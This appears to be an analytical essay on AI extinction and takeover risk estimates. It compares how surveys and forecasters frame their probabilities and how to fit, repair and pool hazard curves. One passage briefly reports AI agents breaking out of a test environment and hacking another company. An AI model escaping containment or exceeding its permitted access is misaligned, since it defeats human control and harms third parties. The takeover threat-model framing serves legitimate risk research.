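| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | "We all die" | None given |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |

Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his figure in a video testimonial, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) blames the deaths on "the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". The last three figures come from Scribner's article.

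Nanda and Hubinger may agree less than they seem to, because someone who sees a 10% risk over all time could put only 1% of it in the next ten years. Their estimates are also both minimums, so they don't show which of the two is more worried.

Scribner's article includes a chart that is easy to misread for another reason. It gives experts' estimates of the probability of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030, with 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The data come from a study of 272 experts by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. According to MIT Sloan, the experts rated each risk under two scenarios, and the chart shows the one in which companies carry on as they are. "Catastrophic harm" must be a far broader category than extinction, because the experts gave false information about a one-in-eight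 chance of causing it within five years. But in an article about AI killing everyone, readers could easily mistake 21.5% for the probability of extinction by 2030.

### Conditions that appear and disappear

News coverage can also add a condition to an estimate. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) presented ESPAI's result as the risk if AI ever becomes smarter than humans. ESPAI's main extinction questions did not include that condition. A reader who gives superintelligence a 50% chance might halve the 5%, even though the respondents had already allowed for the possibility that it never arrives. ESPAI's one conditional question also had a median of 5%, but it was conditional on HLMI and covered every "extremely bad" outcome.

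Some estimates depend on conditions that the speaker doesn't state. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book about superintelligence, distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Suppose one person from each group gives a 60% chance of catastrophe. If they had to assume that governments stop the most dangerous projects, the first might still say 60%, while the second might drop to 5%. The page warns that listeners may assume everybody belongs to the first group and give up on prevention.

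The alignment researcher Paul Christiano measures time from an event instead of from today. In April 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Any of these could be quoted as his P(doom), though the second is more than twice the first over the same horizon.

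Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036 regardless of when powerful AI arrives, while Christiano's ends ten years after it arrives, which would be 2043 if it arrives in 2033 and 2070 if it arrives in 2060. Comparing his 20% with a risk by 2050 therefore requires the chance that powerful AI arrives in time, which those three figures don't include. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The warning gives a rough horizon but no probability, so it could mean a higher total risk than in 2023 or the same risk sooner.

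In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, whether or not AGI arrived in that time. He thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would take longer than a century, so his estimate given AGI within the century would have to be higher. For example, if he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the century and saw no risk otherwise, his conditional estimate would be 20%. Christiano's figure for most humans dying is also 20%, but Ord's estimate includes futures that people survive but do not control.

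### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

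The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly an estimate of AI risk. One respondent put most of their probability on indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

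The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. For someone who expects AGI in 2033, a deadline of 2100 excludes little of the risk, because it leaves 67 years for a catastrophe to happen.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. A straight-line relationship with AGI dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the correlation squared). Most of the disagreement among these respondents must come from other factors, such as how dangerous they think AGI is or what they count as disempowerment.

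The choice of respondents probably raised the 25% figure and brought the 2033 date closer, because people who think AI is safe or AGI is a long way off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Commenters on the results also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and that several other schools of thought were thinly represented. One organiser accepted that the attendees were a selected group but thought they still held a wide range of views. The survey is useful evidence of what influential people in one community believe, but it can't show what AI researchers in general believe. ESPAI's much lower medians come from respondents who weren't selected for concern about extinction.

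### Takeover by AI and mass death

In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the same date. Samotsvety's figure is almost twelve times as high, but the two groups answered different questions in different settings.

| | Samotsvety | XPT superforecasters | Effect on the gap if matched |
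|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Takeover | Over 10% of humans die within five years | Smaller |
| Cause | Misaligned AI | AI, misaligned or not | Larger |
| Condition | No catastrophe before APS-AI | None | Slightly smaller |
| Deadline | 2100 | 2100 | None |
| Forecasters | 13 | 88 | Unknown |
| Incentives | No reciprocal scoring | Reciprocal scoring | Unknown |
| Published figure | Group estimate | Median | Unknown |

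APS-AI is the kind of advanced system in Carlsmith's first premise. Samotsvety's 25% estimate assumes that no other disaster comes first. If, for illustration, such a disaster has a 10% chance, the unconditional probability of takeover is 25% × 90%, or 22.5%.

The harder step is from takeover to mass death, since an AI could seize power without killing many people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average. For the average to be that high, a takeover must have at least a certain probability, p, of killing more than a tenth of humanity. The average is largest when those takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill exactly a tenth, so

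p × 100% + (1 − p) × 10% ≥ 50%

which makes p at least 44%. If the deaths come quickly enough to meet the XPT's definition, Samotsvety's estimate becomes a probability of catastrophe between 10% and 22.5%. That is still about 5 to 11 times the superforecasters' figure. Removing catastrophes without a takeover from the 2.13% would widen the gap again.

The gap would close completely only if fewer than one takeover in ten led to a catastrophe as the XPT defined it. Someone could hold that view, especially if they expect an AI to take over gradually and leave most people alone. On Greenblatt's numbers, though, at least a fivefold difference remains. The XPT's AI experts gave 12%, which is inside the converted range, so the remaining difference looks much like the tournament's disagreement between experts and superforecasters.

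The same conversion can bring estimates closer together. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, more than three times Hubinger's minimum. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow, and Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at 25%. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, close to Hubinger's figure. The horizons still differ, because Greenblatt's 25% allows up to 300 years for the extinction.

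### National security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people, 87% of them current or former US government employees. They recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and warn that this may have attracted people who already see AI as an important issue. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and covered three kinds of risk over three periods:

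| Event | Horizon | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15–75% |
| AI kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
| AI causes human extinction | Fifty years | Most respondents said below 1% |

The least severe event has the shortest horizon and by far the highest probability. Severity matters more than time here, although the answer format also differed, with a free number for loss of control and ranges for the other two events. Even the middle event, the death of about 0.12% of humanity, is much smaller than a catastrophe in the XPT.

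"Operates outside human control" could mean anything from one runaway program to the end of human government. In July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Someone who counts that incident could answer close to 100%, while someone who imagines a permanent takeover could answer 5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that answers clustered at both ends of the scale, which could happen because people had different events in mind or because they disagreed about the same event.

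The survey's publisher overstated two of the results. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thinks it probably won't. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly below their limits.

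### When different questions can still reveal disagreement

Two estimates with different horizons can still show a disagreement if the shorter horizon has the higher probability. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% for extinction within ten years, while the XPT's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Extending Hubinger's horizon to 2100 could not lower his figure, so the difference in horizon can't explain the gap. The difference in when the estimates were made might explain some of it, because he had seen four more years of AI progress. Nanda's 10% doesn't support the same inference because it has no deadline, so some of the risk could fall after 2100.

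A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI might kill everyone* put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. That estimate covers every cause, so it should be higher than an estimate for AI alone, yet Hubinger's estimate for AI is at least a million times higher. The commenter started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a risk of one in 100,000 per decade, and lowered it because humans are unusually resilient. Adjusting for horizon would not settle the dispute, which is about whether the history of mammals is a guide to the risk from a technology that no mammal has faced before.

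Most pairs of estimates are harder to interpret because they differ in ways that have opposite effects on the probability. In 2021, two surveys asked overlapping groups of AI-risk researchers about existential catastrophe. One asked only about catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its operators intended, and its 44 respondents gave a median of 30%. The other asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, and its 75 respondents gave a median of 10%. If the two groups held the same beliefs, the second figure should have been at least as high as the first, by the part–whole rule.

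The first survey had more respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave a median of 70%. Removing them and everyone who named no employer lowers its median only to 26%. The second survey also made people choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Nobody randomly assigned the lists or the respondents, so the data can't show how much each contributed. For the same reason, the 25% from the 2026 summit can't show whether AI safety researchers have become more or less worried since 2021.

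The second survey also asked its respondents about the next 50 years. Their median estimate was 5%, compared with 10% when there was no time limit, and their mean was 12%, compared with 23%. The same group answered both questions in the same survey, so the difference cannot be due to who was asked or when.

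## Combining differently framed estimates into one hazard curve

When the same researchers give 5% for the next 50 years and 10% with no time limit, their answers are two points on one curve of cumulative risk. With enough points, an analyst can draw the curve and read off the risk for dates that no survey covered. The procedure has five steps:

1. Match the events. Estimates of extinction, takeover and catastrophe need converting to one event before they can share a curve. Without a conversion rate, an estimate for a narrower event still sets a minimum for a broader one.
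2. Write each estimate as a constraint on the curve.
3. Choose a model, which determines the shapes the curve can take.
4. Fit the model to the constraints.
5. Report the estimates that don't fit, and how far off they are.

In the second step, C(T) is the cumulative risk of catastrophe by year T, and F(T) is the arrival curve for AGI.

| Estimate | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2050 | C(2050) = 10% |
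| More than 10% within ten years, stated in 2026 | C(2036) > 10% |
| 5%, with no deadline | C(T) levels off at 5% |
| 50% chance of AGI by 2047 | F(2047) = 50% |
| 6% by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | AGI by 2070 and catastrophe by 2100 = 6% × F(2070) |

Using an unconditional estimate where a model needs a conditional one can change the model's results substantially. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI developers and needs the probability of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI overtakes top human experts. Its baseline is 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Its lower case is the 25% that Samotsvety (2022) gave for an AI takeover by 2100, without assuming such a takeoff. The paper acknowledges that the conditional figure should be higher and treats 25% as cautious. Using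 25% instead of 75% cuts the estimated benefit of coordination from 69 percentage points to 21. If both figures are right and refer to the same event, the chance of a full-speed takeoff by 2100 is at most one in three, because 75% of anything larger would exceed 25%.

### The arrival-and-delay model

The model starts from the arrival curve. Suppose AGI arrives in year a. For this to cause a catastrophe by year T, the arrival has to lead to catastrophe at some point, and the catastrophe has to come within T − a years. Multiplying the probabilities and adding up the results for every possible arrival year gives

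C(T) = B(T) + Σ f(a) × r(a) × G(T − a), for all a up to T

Here f(a) is the chance that AGI arrives in year a, and r(a) is the chance that an arrival in that year eventually leads to catastrophe. G(T − a) is the share of those catastrophes that happen within T − a years of the arrival. The years can be added together because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. B(T) is the risk from weaker systems, and it should include only catastrophes that happen before AGI exists, or the sum will count some of them twice.

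The method used for the XPT's medians then turns C(T) into yearly hazards.

In the simplest version, every arrival carries the same risk r, every catastrophe comes exactly d years after arrival, and B(T) is zero. The formula then reduces to C(T) = r × F(T − d), which is the arrival curve multiplied by r and shifted d years later.

The shape of G depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world. Step hazard depends on how far AI advances, so a pause in development stops it, while state hazard builds up for as long as the model exists. G would reach 100% almost at once if AGI brought only a single dangerous step, but could keep rising for centuries if AGI brought only state hazard.

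### Why a constant hazard misleads

With a constant hazard, the chance of surviving another ten years is the same however long the world has already survived. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that no other kind of hazard is memoryless in this way. An analyst with only one estimate may be tempted to assume a constant hazard for AI, which would mean that neither the arrival of AGI nor fifty years of living safely with it changed the risk.

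Take Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% for the decade from September 2026. There are about 7.43 decades from then until the end of 2100, so a constant hazard gives

1 − 0.9^7.43 ≈ 54%

Hubinger said nothing about the other 64 years, so almost all of the increase from 10% to 54% comes from the assumption.

The error is worse for estimates that cover a short, unusual period. Gan converts the 75% risk of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, using the rule that a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). This averages about 0.077 a month. Extending that rate to ten years would make catastrophe 99.99% likely, although the estimate covers only the takeoff.

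Adding a second estimate lets the hazard change. Combining 10% in the first decade with 25% by 2100 gives

h₁ = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year until 2036

h₂ = 1 − (0.75 / 0.9)^(1/64.3) ≈ 0.28% a year afterwards

But the 10% is Hubinger's minimum for extinction, and the 25% is Samotsvety's estimate for takeover, made four years earlier. Possibly nobody believes the combined curve. It also skips the first step of the procedure. If only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt has guessed, then a 10% risk of extinction within ten years requires a 40% risk of takeover within ten years, which is more than Samotsvety's 25% for the whole period to 2100, and no curve can fit both estimates.

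It's better to use one group's answers where possible. Hadshar lists Samotsvety's January 2023 forecasts for AGI as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Assuming no takeover before AGI and a ten-year delay between AGI and takeover, a 25% risk of takeover by 2100 implies about a 32% chance that AGI leads to takeover, and a takeover risk of about 15% by 2050. With no delay, the risk by 2050 is about 19%.

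As with the XPT's forecasts, a falling hazard can also come from uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous at all. A roughly 26% chance that AI poses a 5% yearly risk, and otherwise no risk, gives about the same 10% and 25%.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives a general version of this. If a person's uncertainty about a constant hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), which falls more slowly than it would at a known hazard of k. Fitted to a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first decade, this curve gives about a 45% chance by 2100, compared with 54% for a known constant hazard fitted to the same figure. *Why wait?* (2026) extends the formula to the gamma family, which can represent more or less uncertainty about the hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) explains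 that a mixture of constant rates behaves like the lowest rate in it over very long periods.

### A worked example from ESPAI

ESPAI's two answer formats let us apply the arrival-and-delay model to real data. Suppose again that HLMI brings a 10% risk of catastrophe, but now any catastrophe comes exactly ten years after HLMI. A catastrophe within 20 years of the survey then requires HLMI within 10 years, and one within 40 years requires HLMI within 30.

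The fixed-years medians were 10% after 10 years, 30% after 20 and 50% after 40. A straight line between the last two gives 40% after 30 years, so the risk of catastrophe is 1% within 20 years and 4% within 40. The fixed-probabilities medians were 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. Straight lines between them give 23.3% after 10 years and 63.3% after 30, so the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% within 20 years and 6.3% within 40. Weighting the two formats equally gives a risk of about 1.7% within 20 years and 5.2% within 40.

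The delay is an assumption, so it's worth varying:

| Delay after HLMI | Within 20 years, fixed years | Within 20 years, fixed probabilities | Within 40 years, fixed years | Within 40 years, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 5 years | 2% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 10 years | 1% | 2.3% | 4% | 6.3% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

With the fixed-years answers, a ten-year delay cuts the risk within 20 years by two-thirds, but the risk within 40 years by only a fifth. The average delay matters much more than how the delays are distributed around it. If the catastrophes are spread evenly over the 20 years after HLMI, so that the average delay is still ten years, the fixed-years risks are almost the same as before, at 1.25% within 20 years and 4% within 40. The fixed-probabilities risks are then 2.4% and 6.3%.

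The yearly hazard is roughly the risk per arrival times the rate of arrivals ten years earlier. With the fixed-years answers, the hazard is zero in the first decade, about 0.1% a year in the second, 0.2% in the third and 0.1% in the fourth. The jumps between decades come from drawing straight lines between the medians. A smooth arrival curve would produce a hump instead.

The risk may also depend on when HLMI arrives. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* lists a higher risk of AI takeover among the important considerations about short timelines. Suppose the risk is 20% for arrivals in the first ten years, 10% in the next ten and 5% after that. With the same ten-year delay, the fixed-years answers give

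10% × 20% = 2% within 20 years

10% × 20% + 20% × 10% + 10% × 5% = 4.5% within 40 years

The fixed-probabilities answers give 4.7% and 8%. At 20 years the risk doubles in both formats, because only the earliest and most dangerous HLMI arrivals have had time to cause a catastrophe. At 40 years it rises by about an eighth in the fixed-years format and by about a quarter in the fixed-probabilities format, which puts more arrivals early. The answer format now affects both how likely HLMI is and how dangerous it is on average.

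With a 10% risk and a ten-year delay, replacing ESPAI's arrival curve with the XPT superforecasters' forecasts of when Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI gives a risk of 1.1% by 2050 and 6.4% by 2100. Samotsvety's forecasts give 4.7% and 7.7%. The two risks differ by a factor of more than four by 2050 but only 1.2 by 2100, so a disagreement about timelines alone has much less effect on the risk at the longer horizon.

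### Different curves through the same points

Adamczewski points out that drawing a full curve through three answers adds assumptions that the respondent never made. ESPAI's participants typed numbers into boxes and didn't see the curves that researchers later fitted to them. With two points there is even more freedom. These four curves all give 10% by September 2036 and 25% by the end of 2100:

| Danger after 2036 | Risk by the end of 2050 |
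|---|---|
| None until 2051 | 10% |
| Constant at 0.28% a year | 13.6% |
| Falls steadily as people learn whether AI is dangerous | 17.9% |
| All of it comes before 2051 | 25% |

Every curve already fits the original two points perfectly, so we could distinguish between the curves by asking for another estimate, the risk by 2050.

Analysts often assume the shape of the hazard curve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of 75% risk at full speed and about 40% under a regime in which the government caps each company's risk. To derive a hazard function from these targets, it also assumes that state hazard makes up half of the total and that the "late-hazard" share is 75%. The paper labels these shares as assumptions and its numbers as a scenario, but a reader who saw only the fitted curve could easily mistake its shape for a finding.

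The XPT offers a more revealing case, because a follow-up survey asked a question that can separate the models. Three quite different models, combined with the superforecasters' arrival forecasts, reproduce their medians for extinction caused by AI (0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100). They make different predictions about extinction if AGI arrives by 2070:

| Model | By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | By 2200, if AGI by 2070 |
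|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay, with a 0.28% risk for arrivals by 2040 and 0.66% for later ones | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 16-year delay, with a 0.66% risk for every arrival | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| No delay, with a hazard of 0.015% a year after arrival | 0.73% | 2.2% |
| Superforecasters' actual answers | 1% | 3% |

The risk triples between 2100 and 2200 only in the last model, which has pure state hazard. In the other two, any catastrophe from AGI arriving by 2070 happens by 2086, so the extra century adds no risk. The superforecasters seem to have been thinking of a danger that continues long after AGI arrives.

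None of the models gives a high enough probability, perhaps because the follow-up survey didn't name AI as the cause of extinction and defined AGI differently. The state-hazard model's estimate for the period to 2030 is also too high, at 0.0006%, six times the superforecasters' own figure. The medians also come from groups of different sizes, so the comparison is better evidence about the shape of their views than about the exact hazard.

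A survey designer can distinguish between these models directly by asking for the risk within one, ten and fifty years of AGI. The answers would show how G changes over time without depending on when AGI arrives.

### Repairing incoherent answers

Some sets of answers don't fit any curve. In Osherson, Lane and colleagues, *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, college students estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of them was coherent, but an optimisation method found coherent probabilities close to their answers. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, turned this idea into a way of combining many people's answers. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, developed a much faster version. The method changes the answers p̂ᵢ to new probabilities pᵢ that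 minimise

Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)², with all the pᵢ coherent

Someone who estimates a 12% risk of catastrophe by 2050 and an 8% risk by 2100 is being inconsistent, because the risk by 2100 includes the risk by 2050 and so can't be lower. The nearest consistent pair of estimates is 10% for both dates.

Predd and colleagues prove that repair of this kind never increases the total squared error, whatever happens. In the example, if no catastrophe comes, the error falls from 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.0208 to 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.0200. Individual forecasts can still get worse, as the one for 2100 does here, while the one for 2050 improves. The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the probabilities are small.

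They tested their method on 160 people, each of whom judged 34 events. Many of the events were combinations, such as one stock rising and another falling. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better:

| Subject | Original answers | Each person's answers repaired | Simple average | Everyone's answers repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
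| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately cut the error by 9% to 19%, and repairing everyone's together beat a simple average by 3% to 14%. A related 2008 paper, *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts*, lets people skip questions they don't feel able to answer. That would suit AI surveys, where a computer scientist may have a view on timelines but not on extinction.

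Conditional estimates are harder to repair, because the guarantee depends on linear rules such as "this probability can't exceed that one", and the averaging rule multiplies probabilities. Suppose someone sees no risk of catastrophe without AGI, and gives a 50% chance of AGI, a 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and a 5% chance of catastrophe overall. The first two estimates imply a 10% chance overall. The nearest coherent set of estimates is about 49.3%, 18.1% and 8.9%, which raises the overall risk by almost 80% but barely changes the chance of AGI.

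This happens because squared distance treats a percentage point the same whether the probability is small or large. Predd and colleagues note that their approach extends to other measures, including relative entropy, which penalizes a shift of the same number of points more heavily when the probability is small. A survey could also avoid the multiplication by asking for the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows by 2100. That joint probability follows simple linear rules.

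### Giving coherent people more weight

Incoherence can also help determine how much weight to give each person's answers. Coherence weighting gives less weight to answers that are further from the nearest coherent set. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that repairing and weighting answers improved on a simple average by up to 30%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied credibility weights to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. The weights made the results significantly more accurate than repair alone.

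*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) reanalysed earlier experiments to isolate the effect of weighting people's estimates by their coherence. In one set, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or either of them was the first person on the Moon. Weighting cut the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. It worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they came one after another. Students who knew the answer were coherent either way, but those who were guessing found it harder to stay consistent with an answer they had given 60 questions earlier.

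Weighting people's estimates by their coherence on other questions produced small gains, and almost none when related statements appeared together. Very strong weighting sometimes let people who were coherent, certain and wrong dominate the combined estimate.

These results give only limited support for coherence weighting of AI forecasts. Coherence is a weaker sign of knowledge here because nobody knows the probability of extinction the way some students knew who first walked on the Moon. A person who answers 0% for every horizon and condition is perfectly coherent and would get full weight. Researchers who use the method should separate the questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100 instead of listing them side by side.

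### What repair can hide

One objection to repairing incoherent estimates is that it replaces confusion and real disagreement with tidy numbers that nobody gave. In ESPAI's extinction questions, for example, the mean probability of extinction from human inability to control AI (19.4%) was higher than the mean for AI advances in general (16.2%), even though the general question includes loss of control. Weighted by the number of respondents, the nearest coherent answer is 17.3% for both. Taken literally, this means that loss of control accounts for all of the risk and misuse for none, which few respondents can have believed. The repaired figures also no longer show that the wording had an effect.

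The method works best when errors are random. Predd and colleagues show that it finds the most likely coherent beliefs if each answer is a true belief plus random noise. But ESPAI's fixed-years format gives later dates for nearly every milestone than the other format does, and averaging over more people won't remove an error they share. The method splits the difference between the two formats, even if one is much closer to what people believe.

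Adamczewski considers a more radical version of the objection, that expert opinion may be "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on framing. He replies that scientists routinely combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He also notes that the researchers who kept HLMI and FAOL separate still merged the two answer formats. This is a fair defence of publishing a combined curve, but the original answers and the size of each adjustment should appear beside it, because readers should interpret an adjustment of one percentage point very differently from one of thirty.

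The order of repairing and pooling also matters. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) examines whether analysts should repair incoherent beliefs before or after pooling them. Suppose one person gives 12% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, and another gives 2% and 10%. Repairing first and then averaging gives 6% and 10%. Averaging first gives 7% and 9%, which is already coherent, so the first person's mistake goes unnoticed. Repairing first is safer because it shows who was incoherent and by how much.

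### Pooling curves from different people

The pooling method can change the result more than the choice of model can. Suppose three forecasters expect constant hazards of 0.01%, 0.1% and 2% a year from the end of 2026. Their probabilities of catastrophe by the end of 2100 are 0.7%, 7.1% and 77.6%.

| Method | Pooled risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Median of the three risks | 7.1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 11.1% |
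| Mean of the three risks | 28.5% |
| Mean of the three hazards, then compounded | 40.7% |

The last two rows differ because averaging the hazards gives the most worried forecaster a third of the weight in every year. But if the world survives until 2090, that forecaster is probably wrong and should count for less by then. The correct pooled hazard weights each person's hazard hᵢ by the chance Sᵢ they gave of surviving until that year:

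h(t) = Σ Sᵢ(t) × hᵢ / Σ Sᵢ(t)

The pooled hazard falls from 0.70% in the first year to 0.26% in the last, although no forecaster expects the hazard to change. Disagreement between forecasters produces this fall, just as one person's uncertainty about the hazard would. A pooled curve with a falling hazard is therefore weak evidence that anyone expects AI to become safer.

The choice between the first three rows depends on what the number is for. The median describes a typical forecaster. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, has scored slightly better than the ordinary mean on resolved forecasting questions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. If one of them is right and there is no way to tell which, the ordinary mean is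 the correct probability. That seems closer to the situation with AI catastrophe, where forecasters often start from incompatible pictures of what AI will do.

Adamczewski tried to make the geometric mean usable for ESPAI's timelines by replacing extreme answers with fixed limits. Limits of 10% and 90% gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean, but other limits gave very different curves, so he rejected the method for a headline figure. It would be even less suitable for extinction estimates, since a 10% minimum would replace most of the answers.

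Analysts can also average dates instead of probabilities (quantile averaging). Suppose one person is sure that AGI will arrive in the 2030s and another is sure of the 2070s, and each spreads the probability evenly over the decade. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve that reaches 50% by the end of the 2030s, stays flat for thirty years and rises again in the 2070s. Averaging their dates puts AGI in the 2050s, which both rule out. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that quantile averaging tends to give more confident forecasts because it leaves out the spread caused by disagreement.

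Whatever the method, it's better to calculate each person's risk first and then pool the results than to pool timelines and conditional risks separately. ESPAI's data make this partly possible, since many participants gave both a timeline for HLMI and a probability of an "extremely bad" outcome if HLMI exists. An analyst could multiply the two for each person, assume a delay between HLMI and the outcome, and average the resulting curves.
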